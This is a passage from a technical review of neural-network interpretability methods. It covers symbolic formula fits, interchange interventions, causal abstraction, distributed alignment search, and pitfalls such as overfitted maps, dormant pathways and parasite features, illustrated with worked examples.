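The networks learned to copy, reverse or interleave lists of one to six letters. Interleaving takes letters from the two ends in turn, so Q M Z V R becomes Q R M V Z. McCoy and colleagues used MLPs, GRUs (recurrent networks similar to LSTMs), transformers and "bottleneck" transformers, whose decoder receives only the vector at the first position. An ordinary transformer's encoder gives the decoder a separate vector for each letter, so the formula needs only one filler and one role per vector. In the other three architectures, a single vector must represent the whole list, which makes the test harder.

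They trained ten networks for each combination of task and architecture and tried five role schemes on each. The table shows the roles for the list Q M Z C.

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right-to-left | 4th from end | 3rd from end | 2nd from end | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from end | 2nd and 3rd from end | 3rd and 2nd from end | 4th and last |
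| Neighbours | start, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, end |
| Bag-of-words | present | present | present | present |

With the bidirectional scheme, the decoder averaged over 99% correct outputs from the formula's encodings in eleven of the twelve combinations of task and architecture. The exception was bottleneck transformers trained to reverse, where it averaged 97.3%. The form of the encoding depended on the task. Left-to-right roles tended to fit networks that copy, and right-to-left roles tended to fit networks that reverse, but neither usually fitted networks that interleave.

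### Controls

A formula with enough adjustable numbers might fit anything. But the neighbour scheme, with 729 roles, always did worse than the bidirectional scheme, with 21. This comparison is imperfect because each role vector had only 20 numbers, so the 729 roles could not all be independent of one another. Comparing the left-to-right and right-to-left schemes is cleaner, since both have six roles and the same number of adjustable values, and their results still often differed widely.

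The bag-of-words scheme gives every letter the same role, so its encodings carry no information about order. It failed on all three tasks, as expected if the decoder needs the order. McCoy and colleagues also trained networks to sort lists alphabetically, where the input order is irrelevant. Bag-of-words roles worked reasonably well there, but other schemes did better. The best scheme for each architecture averaged between 87.1% and 97.9%, so the encodings of sorting networks may fit a role scheme only roughly, or may use roles that nobody tried.

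In the most revealing control, McCoy and colleagues used a known encoder that gave each combination of letter and position its own random vector, so the vectors for "A in first place" and "A in second place" were unrelated. The encoder added up these vectors and stayed fixed while a transformer decoder learned to copy lists from the sums. DISCOVER approximated this network very well, even though the encoder did not represent letters and positions separately. A good fit on familiar combinations therefore does not rule out a lookup table of letter-position pairs.

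### Combinations left out of the fit

To rule out such a table, McCoy and colleagues refitted the formula without certain pairs, such as C in third place, and then tested it on lists that contained those pairs. A formula with one vector for C and another for third place can compute their combination, even though a table of pairs would have no entry for it.

The comparison score accounts for clever guessing. Suppose three of the six letters in a list are in unfamiliar positions. The decoder might place the other three correctly and assign the unfamiliar ones to the gaps at random. There are $3!=6$ possible arrangements, so the guess succeeds one time in six. With $n$ unfamiliar letter-position pairs, the chance is $1/n!$.

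With more unfamiliar pairs, the formulas scored well above this level in every setting except transformers trained to interleave, though some results varied a lot between runs. The formula failed completely on the network with random pair vectors, which confirms that the test detects what it should.

These results depend partly on a penalty in the fit that discourages long filler and role vectors. If the vectors are long enough, the formula can learn a separate encoding for each pair, as the table does. In the three language models (described below) used to set the penalty's strength, accuracy on lists with five unfamiliar pairs was 0% without the penalty and 86–90% with it.

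McCoy and colleagues withheld the pairs only from the formula, so the networks had trained on them. The test therefore shows that a network encodes familiar combinations in a regular way, but not that it can handle new ones. If training shapes each combination's encoding separately but pushes them all into the same pattern, nothing makes a combination absent from training fit that pattern. McCoy and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for why networks with such regular encodings often fail on new combinations.

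### Language models

McCoy and colleagues next tested whether seven language models store a whole sentence or list in the vector for the full stop that ends it. They trained a separate transformer to reconstruct the preceding words from that vector alone. The transformer was always right for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It was typically right more than 85% of the time for lists of nouns and more than half the time for complicated sentences.

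They then gave this transformer the formula's vectors instead. It again reconstructed every simple sentence when the roles were subject, verb and object. Bidirectional roles worked well for lists and complicated sentences. Roles based on grammatical position did worse, so these vectors seem to store mainly word order.

For complicated sentences, the formula's vectors worked better than the model's own. Substituting them at the middle layer of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, raised accuracy from 71% to 96%. McCoy and colleagues infer that the model implements a symbolic structure imperfectly and that the formula supplies a clean version of it. This fits Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. However, fitting a formula to many sentences also discards whatever the formula cannot predict, which may include information the model uses for other purposes.

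Since the reconstruction relied on a newly trained decoder, it could not show that a language model itself uses this structure. In a further experiment, McCoy and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20b solve arithmetic problems and syllogisms, predict the output of short Python programs, and rewrite sentences in three ways. They replaced the model's vectors in every layer, for all tokens (words or parts of words) whose vectors varied between problems, and let the model generate its answer from the replacements. With the best role scheme, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's own on all six tasks.

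That scheme is much richer than the ones for lists. It treats each token's vector as a record of that token and all the earlier ones. Each recorded token's role names both its own position in the problem and that of the token the vector belongs to. A position in arithmetic can be "the second number, with a minus sign, in an expression that has contained only a plus so far". The experimenters wrote a program to work out these positions, so the program does part of the analysis of each problem for the formula. The success shows that the model can work from vectors organised this way, but not how it produces them from the text.

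On unfamiliar combinations, the formulas for GPT-OSS-20b again did well above the guessing level in five of the six tasks. Arithmetic was the exception.

### Editing one part of an encoding

Because the formula is a sum, one can replace a single part of it. In the two-letter example, "B in second place" contributes (6,0,2,0) and "A in second place" contributes (2,0,4,0). Subtracting the first from the encoding of AB and adding the second gives

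$$(7,1,4,2)-(6,0,2,0)+(2,0,4,0)=(3,1,6,2),$$

which is the encoding of AA. McCoy and colleagues made such edits to the networks' own vectors, using contributions taken from the fitted formula, and checked whether the output changed to match. In the list networks, the edits almost always worked.

In GPT-OSS-20b, they tried 31 kinds of edit, which had the intended effect 90.3% of the time on average. For example, they gave the model the problem −2 + 3 × −4 and edited the 3 to an 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Such edits worked 97.8% of the time. Other edits moved an element without changing it. After they moved "polite" from the object of a sentence to the subject, the model rewrote the sentence as if the adjective had always been there. Such moves worked 98.0% of the time in one of the rewriting tasks.

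An edit that moves an adjective might change only its place in the word order. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared edits that move an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions. If only word order matters, an edit made for one sentence structure should also work on the other. Edits applied to the matching structure worked 94% to 100% of the time. In 12 of the 16 mismatched cases, the edits worked at most 7% of the time. The other four cases, all involving relative clauses, ranged from 38% to 61%, so word order probably plays some part there.

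These edits are evidence for control, the third of the four claims about what it means to learn a rule. They are especially persuasive because McCoy and colleagues fitted the formula without using any edits. In contrast, researchers often train an alignment map (explained in the next section) on the interventions themselves.

### What the formula leaves open

The experimenter chooses the roles, so a poor fit may mean only that she chose the wrong ones. A good fit can also lead her to overestimate what the network represents. Bidirectional roles, for example, can fit a network that tracks position only from the left, because the formula can learn to ignore the position counted from the right. A good fit therefore shows that the role scheme includes the information the decoder uses, but the scheme may include more than the network stores. McCoy and colleagues did not look for the smallest scheme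 that works, since they wanted to know whether any formula of this type fits.

They also describe only the structure of the encodings and do not claim that networks compute tensor products. Copying, reversing and interleaving rearrange letters without combining them into anything new, and XOR shows why this matters. If an encoding contains one filler-role pair for each of two bits, then

$$E(0,0)+E(1,1)=E(0,1)+E(1,0).$$

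A linear probe therefore cannot read XOR from such an encoding, just as it cannot read XOR from the raw bits. So the formula can describe a layer that stores a rule's inputs, but not one that has already computed XOR in a linearly readable form. To describe that layer, the experimenter would have to think of the intermediate variable "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" beforehand and add it as another element with its own role. She could then use DISCOVER to test for it.

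### Formulas for the output

Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, also replace a network with a symbolic formula, but their formula reproduces the network's outputs without using its activations. They divide an input into $n$ parts, such as words or patches of an image, and run the network on all $2^n$ combinations of masked and visible parts. The formula is a weighted sum of AND and OR terms. An AND term adds its weight when every part in a certain set is visible, and an OR term adds its weight when at least one part in its set is visible.

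The expansion of XOR given earlier, $x_1+x_2-2x_1x_2$, is an example of such a formula. If an input counts as visible when it is on and masked when it is off, the product $x_1x_2$ is an AND term. We compute the weights starting from the smallest sets of inputs. Each set's weight is the output when only its members are on, minus the weights of all the smaller sets inside it. XOR is 0 with both inputs off and 1 with either input on alone. It is 0 with both on, so the weight of the pair is $0-1-1=-2$.

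The same procedure works for every function of on-off inputs, because there are as many sets as outputs ($2^n$ of each) and each new weight corrects whatever error remains. It would match a lookup table or a random function as exactly as it matches a rule. An exact match is therefore no evidence that a network is symbolic, and any evidence has to come from how few terms the formula needs.

Adding OR terms can make the formula shorter. For example, XOR can be written as "OR minus AND", which has two terms instead of three. When both AND and OR terms are allowed, many formulas fit the same outputs. Among those that match every output within a small tolerance, Zhang, Ren and Lou choose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights. This procedure favours short formulas, but it cannot find one if no short formula fits closely enough.

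The tests covered image networks, language models and a network for three-dimensional shapes. An input with ten parts has 2,048 possible terms, counting both kinds. The average number of terms with more than negligible weight ranged from 10.2 to 79.1, depending on the network. The 100 largest terms accounted for about 99.7% of the variation in outputs across all the masked versions. Some terms also recurred across inputs. A list of 100 terms covered 83.0% of the important ones for photographs of faces with glasses, and 68.7% for models of motorbikes.

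The results are consistent with the preference for low-degree functions described earlier. In an image network, terms with one or two parts dominated after eight passes through the training data. Terms with more parts grew later, as the network began to overfit. A second network trained on different images shared over 70% of the effect of single-part terms, but only about a third of the effect of six-part terms.

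Zhang, Ren and Lou offer a mathematical explanation for why the formulas are short. They derive a limit on the number of important terms, assuming that the average output rises smoothly as more parts of the input become visible. The limit also depends on how far positive and negative terms cancel, which they measured instead of deriving.

XOR breaks the first condition, since its average output goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0 as the number of active inputs rises from zero to two. With more bits, parity keeps alternating between 0 and 1. Written with AND terms alone, the parity of ten bits has 1,023 terms, with weights up to 512 in magnitude. Yet parity is a simple rule, and it is a single product when each bit is coded as 1 or −1. The number of terms therefore measures simplicity only relative to the chosen building blocks, and a long AND-OR formula does not show that a network lacks a rule.

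Zhang, Ren and Lou say their formula is not fully equivalent to the function a network models, and they regard AND-OR terms as one possible way to describe that function. The terms describe the network as a whole and do not correspond to particular parts of it. The three parity networks from the discussion of probes work differently, one with an XOR gate, one with a neuron per row and one by counting bits, but they would all get the same formula because they give the same outputs.

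## Changing internal states to see whether the output follows the rule

Changing hidden activations can sometimes distinguish networks that give identical answers, such as the three parity networks. This tests the control claim that changing a variable's value should change the answer as the rule predicts.

### The interchange intervention

To give a variable a new value, an experimenter needs to know which activations represent that value. An interchange intervention copies those activations from a run of the same network on a different input.

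In the earlier task with two pairs of objects, which researchers call hierarchical equality, the answer is true if the statements "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" are both true or both false.

1. Run the network on a base input (a, a, b, c). The first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is false.
2. Run it on a source input (d, e, f, f). Here only the second pair matches, so the answer is again false.
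3. Run the base input once more, but replace the activations that supposedly stand for "the first pair is equal" with those from the source run.
4. Compare the network's answer with the rule's. Both pairs now count as unequal, so the answer should be true.

These two inputs make a good test because each gives "false" on its own. The output would stay "false" if the swap did nothing or if it copied the source's whole hidden state. It becomes "true" only if the swap changes one variable and leaves the other alone.

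Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small hand-built network on which this works exactly. In a slightly adapted form, it takes four bits, and its first hidden layer consists of two XOR gates:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3).$$

Let $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_3+h_4$, so that each is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it does not. The later layers compute

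$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big),$$

and the network answers "true" when $y$ is 0.

| Run | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | $h_4$ | $y$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1,1,0,1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source (1,0,0,0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base with the source's $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | true |

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network and the rule agree. For $N$ swaps,

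$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{network's answer after swap } k=\text{rule's answer after swap } k\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are the same and 0 otherwise.

The hand-built network has 16 possible inputs and so 256 combinations of base and source. Its IIA over all of them is 100%. A swap that had no effect would still score 50%, because the source and base have the same value of the variable in half the combinations. Swapping $h_1$ alone scores 69%, since $h_1$ detects only one of the two ways two bits can differ. A middling score is hard to interpret because the experimenter may have found only part of the variable, or the network may follow the rule only part of the time.

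### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends this test from one variable to a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a fixed value.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two translations exist. One, $\tau$, turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and the other, $\omega$, turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. For every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers, they must satisfy

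$$\tau\big(\text{network run with } i\big)=\text{algorithm run with } \omega(i).$$

Intervening on the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

In a constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons, and the groups don't overlap. The hand-built network meets this condition. Its first two neurons represent whether the first pair is equal, which is true when $h_1=h_2$, and the next two represent whether the second pair is equal. The second hidden layer doesn't correspond to anything in the algorithm, which is allowed because an abstraction may leave out detail.

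In practice, experimenters can't try every possible value, so they test only those that some input produces. The definition also doesn't guarantee that only one algorithm fits a network, and later exhaustive searches of small XOR networks found examples of this problem.

### Distributed alignment search

A trained network may spread each variable over many neurons. Let $P$ stand for "the first pair is equal" and $Q$ for "the second pair is equal", with 1 for true and −1 for false, and suppose that two neurons hold

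$$u=\frac{P-Q}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{P+Q}{\sqrt2}.$$

For the base input in the example, $P=1$ and $Q=-1$, so the neurons' values are $(\sqrt2,0)$. For the source, they are $(-\sqrt2,0)$. Swapping $u$ reproduces the source's entire state, and swapping $v$ changes nothing. The answer stays false either way, even though the network represents both variables.

$P$ and $Q$ reappear when we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, since $(u+v)/\sqrt2=P$ and $(v-u)/\sqrt2=Q$. If we swap $P$ in these coordinates and rotate the axes back, the neurons' values are $(0,-\sqrt2)$. This is the state for two unequal pairs, and the answer is true.

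Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced, finds such a rotation by training. Let $R$ be the rotation and let $D$ be a matrix that keeps the first $k$ coordinates and sets the others to zero. The state after the swap is

$$\hat h=R^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,R\,h_{\text{base}}+D\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big],$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The experimenter chooses a layer and a value of $k$, then adjusts $R$ so that the network's answers after many swaps match the rule's. The network's own weights stay fixed. She then measures IIA on swaps that she kept out of training.

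Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the original DAS experiments on hierarchical equality. Their network had three layers of 16 neurons and was over 99% accurate on objects described by four numbers each. They tested three algorithms:

- one that computes both equalities and then compares them;
- one that computes only the first equality, then gets the answer in a single step;
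- one that merely copies the first object and then gets the answer in a single step.

Swapping individual neurons generally gave the lowest interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Linear maps (rotations, possibly combined with a reflection) did better on the first two algorithms, but their IIA fell substantially in the third layer, as in the original experiments. This suggests that the network represents the equalities early and has merged them into an answer by the third layer. IIA for the copying algorithm stayed near 50% everywhere, so the method did not give every algorithm a high score.

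In *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025) allowed any invertible linear map, which can stretch the axes as well as rotate them.

### When the map does the computing

A linear map will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and there is growing evidence that networks store some variables this way. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible, non-linear maps, but such a map can compute the rule on its own.

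One example is a circuit with two inner variables, which Geiger and colleagues use to illustrate that one can divide the same system into variables in different ways. $D_1$ represents whether the first pair of inputs is equal. $D_2$ is the final answer, which the circuit computes directly from all four inputs and copies to the output. $D_1$ therefore has no effect on the output, like the silent neuron in the XOR example.

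We can also describe the circuit with two new variables, $B_1=D_1$ and $B_2$ = "$D_1$ and $D_2$ have the same value". During normal operation, $B_2$ is true exactly when the second pair is equal. $B_1$ and $B_2$ always determine $D_1$ and $D_2$, so this description loses no information. Yet it makes the circuit look as if it computes two equalities and then compares them.

| | $D_1$ | $D_2$ (the answer) | $B_1$ | $B_2$ |
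|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (a, a, b, c) | true | false | true | false |
| Source (d, e, f, f) | false | false | false | true |
| After swapping $B_1$ | false | true | false | false |

The swap gives the answer that the two-step rule predicts because it overwrites $D_2$, the finished answer, with a value that the translation computed.

Sutter and colleagues proved that some such map always exists if the alignment map can be any reversible function. For a given task, any algorithm that solves it is then an abstraction of any network that meets these conditions:

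- One could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- At every layer, different inputs produce different activations.
- At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it without a tie.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
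- The network solves the task.

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. In outline:

1. Inputs and the swaps based on them can be numbered, so the states they produce at a layer can be too. The map recodes these states so that each coordinate, taken alone, identifies the state it came from. A single real number has room for this.
2. The coordinate assigned to a variable therefore identifies the source, which fixes the variable's value. The spare coordinate identifies the base.
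3. A swap between different inputs puts together coordinates from two states and creates a code that no unswapped state has. This code contains enough information to work out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
4. The reverse map has to turn the new code back into activations, and it can use any activations not already taken. The proof picks some from which the network gives the algorithm's answer. They never run out, because a small enough change to a state leaves the answer the same, so each answer has a continuous region of states and only a numbered list of them is in use.

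The finished map is in effect a list of every possible swap and its correct answer. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

The three parity networks show what difference it makes. Take all 64 combinations of a base row and a source row, and swap the variable "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$". The best possible IIA for each network follows from a direct count:

| Hidden layer | Linear map | Unrestricted map |
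|---|---|---|
| XOR gate | 100% | 100% |
| One neuron per row | 75% | 100% |
| Count of bits | at most 62.5% | 62.5% |

In the lookup table, the output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons, so a linear swap adds the same amount to the output whatever $x_3$ is. But turning "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" on should raise the output when $x_3$ is off and lower it when $x_3$ is on, which no fixed amount can do. An unrestricted map doesn't have this limit, and it makes the lookup table look exactly like the network with the XOR gate.

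The theorem doesn't apply to the counting network because the network doesn't meet the second condition. Three different rows have a count of 1, and no map can recover which of them the network received. So an unrestricted search can still rule out an algorithm that needs information the layer has lost, but it can't distinguish a network that computes with a variable from one that stores every case.

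### High scores from untrained networks

Proving that a map exists does not show that training can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear maps, using a type of neural network that can be run backwards. On hierarchical equality, these maps reached near-perfect IIA in all three layers for the first two algorithms. So the third layer had kept the information about the equalities, but the linear maps had been unable to manipulate it. Any conclusion about where a network holds a variable therefore depends on an assumption about how the network stores variables.

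The more damaging result is that the most complex map reached over 80% IIA on a network with random weights, for the algorithm that computes both equalities. An untrained network has not learned equality, so the map accounts for most of that score. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. A high IIA is still possible because a swap can produce a state that no ordinary input produces, and the map can send that state to activations that give the right answer even if the network's ordinary answers are wrong.

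The copying algorithm again stayed near 50%, even with a non-linear map. Sutter and colleagues suspect their map was too small, since the hidden activations seem to identify the first object. Learned maps therefore fall short of what the theorem shows is possible, at least at this size.

The same problem appeared in Pythia, a family of language models with public snapshots from throughout training. The models read a sentence that introduced Juana and Kristi, followed by "Kristi gave it to", and had to continue with "Juana". The hypothesised variable was whether the giver was the first or second person named. Models with 31 and 70 million parameters never learned the task, yet non-linear maps could still align the hypothesised algorithm with them. The maps also reached 100% alignment accuracy on untrained models of every size.

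As training went on, simpler maps were enough to reach a high IIA. The 410-million-parameter model began to solve the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA at every snapshot, including the untrained one. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its IIA roughly followed the model's own accuracy. Simpler maps also improved as the equality network trained.

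A reasonable interpretation is that training puts the variable into a form that later layers can use easily. Sutter and colleagues lean towards this view but say they cannot justify it formally. Researchers have no agreed way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, so these maps may also have learned part of the task.

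### States the network never produces

Even with a restricted map, a swap can create states outside the range the network normally visits. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*.

Suppose the natural states for one class fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. If the source is at $(r,0)$ and the base at $(0,r)$, copying the source's first coordinate into the base gives $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it is $r\sqrt2$ from the centre. Grant and colleagues proved that, with enough swaps, some results will fall outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

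They also measured the effect for three common kinds of intervention, including a version of DAS on a seven-billion-parameter language model. In each case, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from each other. They did not take this alone as a reason to reject the methods.

The difference is harmless for many purposes if later layers do not respond to it. If the next layer multiplies its input $h$ by a matrix $W$ and the swap adds a vector $v$ with $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$. The difference is also harmless if later layers use only the sign of a variable and the swap changes only its size.

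Changing an internal state can be harmful when it activates a neuron that natural inputs leave at zero. In one of Grant and colleagues' examples, a network answers "A" if the sum of three ReLU neurons is above zero. An experimenter takes the average difference between A states and B states in the previous layer and adds it to each B state.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
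| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The network now answers "A" for both shifted inputs, but it reaches the first answer through neuron 3, which no natural input activates. The first result is therefore weak evidence about how the network normally recognises an A, even though getting the answer "A" seems to confirm that the experimenter has found how the network separates the classes.

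Grant and colleagues then add another layer with a third possible answer, C, and a number that represents the context. With the first shifted input, the network switches from A to C when that number goes above 0.75, whereas on natural inputs it never answers C while the number is below 1. An experimenter who tested only low values would see only the expected answer and miss this side effect.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues penalised the map for producing swapped states far from the average natural state with the same variable values. In the seven-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this kind of penalty alone cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues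 caution that a smaller divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

### Dormant pathways

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described how a linear swap can succeed without finding a variable the network uses. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the swap combines two directions in the hidden layer. The first separates the inputs but has no influence on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it does not vary between inputs, but it would change the output if activated.

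Swapping internal states can change the output through a path the network doesn't normally use, as an example with two neurons shows. Neuron $d$ is −1 for one class of inputs and 1 for the other, but its outgoing weight is zero. Neuron $m$ has a large outgoing weight but is 0 for every input. The base input gives $(d,m)=(-1,0)$ and the source input gives $(1,0)$. Replacing the base's component along the diagonal $(1,1)$ with the source's moves the base to $(0,1)$. This activates $m$, which changes the output. The change depends on the class because the swap transfers information from $d$ to $m$, which never happens in normal operation.

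Wu and colleagues replied that using a silent direction does not in itself make a swap misleading. A network may represent a variable along a direction that only partly overlaps with the direction that affects later layers. Suppose that two neurons always have the same value $P$ and that only the second has an outgoing weight. The diagonal then describes well how the layer represents $P$, although the first neuron's component is silent. A swap along the diagonal turns the base's state into the source's, so it creates no unusual state. Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating swaps, and that whether they count as illusions depends on the definition of causality.

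The reply shows that a silent component is not enough to discredit a swap, but it does not refute the first example. Checking whether the swapped states occur naturally distinguishes the two examples, since $(0,1)$ never occurs in the first network and every swapped state occurs in the second.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues found a more general problem that remains even when nothing is dormant. Their thought experiment starts with a language model that matches verbs to singular and plural subjects. They add a neuron that records the subject's grammatical gender but has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the output. A linear map can still make gender appear to control whether the model writes "is" or "are".

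Let $g$ be the gender neuron, with −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine, and let $n$ be a direction that makes the verb singular below 0 and plural above 0. All the subjects are singular, so $n=-1$ throughout. Define the coordinates

$$z_1=g+n,\qquad z_2=g,$$

from which one can recover $g=z_2$ and $n=z_1-z_2$. "The man" has $z=(-2,-1)$ and "the woman" has $z=(0,1)$. Copying $z_1$ from "the woman" into "the man" gives $(0,-1)$, which means $g=-1$ and $n=1$. The verb becomes plural. In the other direction, the swap gives $n=-3$ and the verb stays singular. On these two swaps, the model behaves as if it followed the rule "feminine subjects take plural verbs".

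A pure rotation is more limited because it can change $n$ by at most half the difference in $g$, which here is 1. That is only enough to reach the boundary between singular and plural, not to cross it. If the gender values were further apart, a rotation would work too.

Their theorem gives conditions under which an invertible linear map of this kind must exist. It needs a direction that separates the inputs into two classes and a different direction that controls the output, and it holds whether or not the network links the two. The map turns each unit of difference along the first into a push of some size $a$ along the second. Suppose that:

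- the classes are at least $2s$ apart along the first direction, and members of the same class differ by at most $w$;
- any push larger than $F$ is enough to change the output, and no push smaller than $m$ changes it.

Swaps between classes work if $2sa>F$, and swaps within a class leave the output alone if $wa<m$. Some value of $a$ satisfies both conditions when

$$\frac{F}{2s}<\frac{m}{w}.$$

This holds when each class is compact and the two classes are far apart. Sutter and colleagues prove a similar theorem for rotations under stricter conditions. They call the resulting false variable a parasite feature when the two directions have no causal link in the network.

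They then looked for parasite features in language models, using a rotation followed by an invertible linear map on two coordinates. In Pythia-1b, swaps found this way made the subject's gender strongly influence whether the model preferred a singular or a plural verb. Rotations alone had some effect but did not consistently produce such a strong influence.

The second case tests a variable that a researcher might really propose. Llama 3.1 8B solves over 99% of two-digit additions. It might do this by adding the ones digits, recording whether to carry one, and then adding the tens digits and any carry. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which has no carry, replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly richer map found one that worked well on new problems.

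To see why it worked, Sutter and colleagues moved the model's state to points across the plane defined by the two coordinates. Problems with and without a carry lay on opposite sides along one diagonal, but moving the state along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10. When they repeated the test with subject-verb agreement, each class of sentence instead lay in the region that produced the kind of verb it requires.

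They also removed the whole plane from the model's activations. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed random planes instead. The model hardly needs this plane to add numbers, though networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

The agreement case is convincing because gender and verb number are unrelated in English. The addition case is less certain. A carry should raise the answer by 10, so the rule itself links the two directions, and the verdict depends on the layout of the plane and the small effect of removing it. Sutter and colleagues add that the model may still represent the carry in a non-linear form.

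### Which checks answer which objections

The theorem about unrestricted maps doesn't apply if the map is restricted to rotations or other linear maps. With the parity networks, this restriction lowers the lookup table's score from 100% back to 75%. But a linear map can miss variables the network uses. The restriction also doesn't help with dormant pathways or parasite features, since the examples of both use linear maps.

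Success on unseen inputs is also evidence against the kind of map in the theorem, which stores answers for known swaps and isn't guaranteed to work on others. But the unseen inputs have to differ in kind from the training inputs, because the score of over 80% on an untrained equality network came from held-out swaps drawn in the same way as the training swaps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing in the language-model task, IIA on the new names was low. A parasite feature could still pass this stricter test, because a direction that separates masculine from feminine nouns in general will also separate nouns that weren't used to train the map.

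Testing an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the score the map can produce by itself, much as random labels do for a probe. The useful figure is the trained network's gain over that copy. This comparison exposes the worst non-linear maps, but a parasite feature may depend on directions that only training creates. The untrained copy would then score low, and the false variable would look genuine. A better control is to test a nonsense rule on the trained network. If gender appears to control the verb about as well as the subject's number does, the success with number is weak evidence.

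Checking whether swapped states resemble natural ones helps rule out dormant pathways, which affect the output only when a direction takes a value it never normally has. The check is less reliable against parasite features because the controlling direction may vary naturally, so the swapped state can be one that often occurs on other inputs. Fitting the map without swaps, as McCoy and colleagues did with their symbolic formula, should help more, because the fitting process then doesn't reward connecting a direction that separates inputs with one that changes outputs.

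In their account of computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues connect these problems to an older one in philosophy. Early theories held that a physical system implements a computation if its states can be mapped to the computation's states in a way that preserves the transitions between them. "Triviality arguments" persuaded many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Geiger and colleagues require the mapping to preserve the effects of interventions as well. They accept that loose limits on the mapping could still lead to too many claims about what a system represents, and argue that generalisation and prediction are the best way to approach the question.

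By that standard, the theorem's map is uninformative. Building it requires the algorithm's output for every swap, so there are no swaps left to predict. A rotation is informative if it is fitted to a few kinds of object and then predicts the effect of swaps on other kinds.

Parasite features are harder to rule out this way. The gender map can correctly predict how a swap will affect a new sentence, but that doesn't show how the model chooses a verb without intervention. Testing that requires predictions about the network's ordinary behaviour. If a network adds by using a carry variable at a certain place, damage there should cause errors on sums that need a carry, and when an undamaged network gets the carry wrong, the tens digit should be off by one. The plane in Llama did poorly on the first test, because the model still added almost perfectly without it.

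## Reading the computation from the weights

Researchers who analyse a network's weights, instead of intervening on its hidden states, aim to show completeness, the most demanding of the four claims about learning a rule. They have come closest with small networks trained on Boolean formulas, a satisfiability problem and modular addition. Many of these networks follow a precise method, though often not the textbook one.

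### Codes spread over several neurons

The hand-built AND gate needs one neuron. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit propose that trained networks compute the same AND on several neurons at once. They call this set of neurons the AND's code, and the general idea feature channel coding. In their example, the code for "$x_3$ and $x_6$" consists of neurons 4 and 10. Both neurons have a weight of 1 from inputs 3 and 6, a weight of 0 from every other input and a bias of −1. Each therefore computes

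$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3+x_6-1),$$

which is 1 only if both inputs are on, and the next layer can add up the two copies.

The copies become useful when codes share neurons. Suppose "$x_2$ and $x_4$" uses neurons 1 and 2, and "$x_7$ and $x_9$" uses neurons 2 and 3. Neuron 2 then has a weight of 1 from each of the four inputs.

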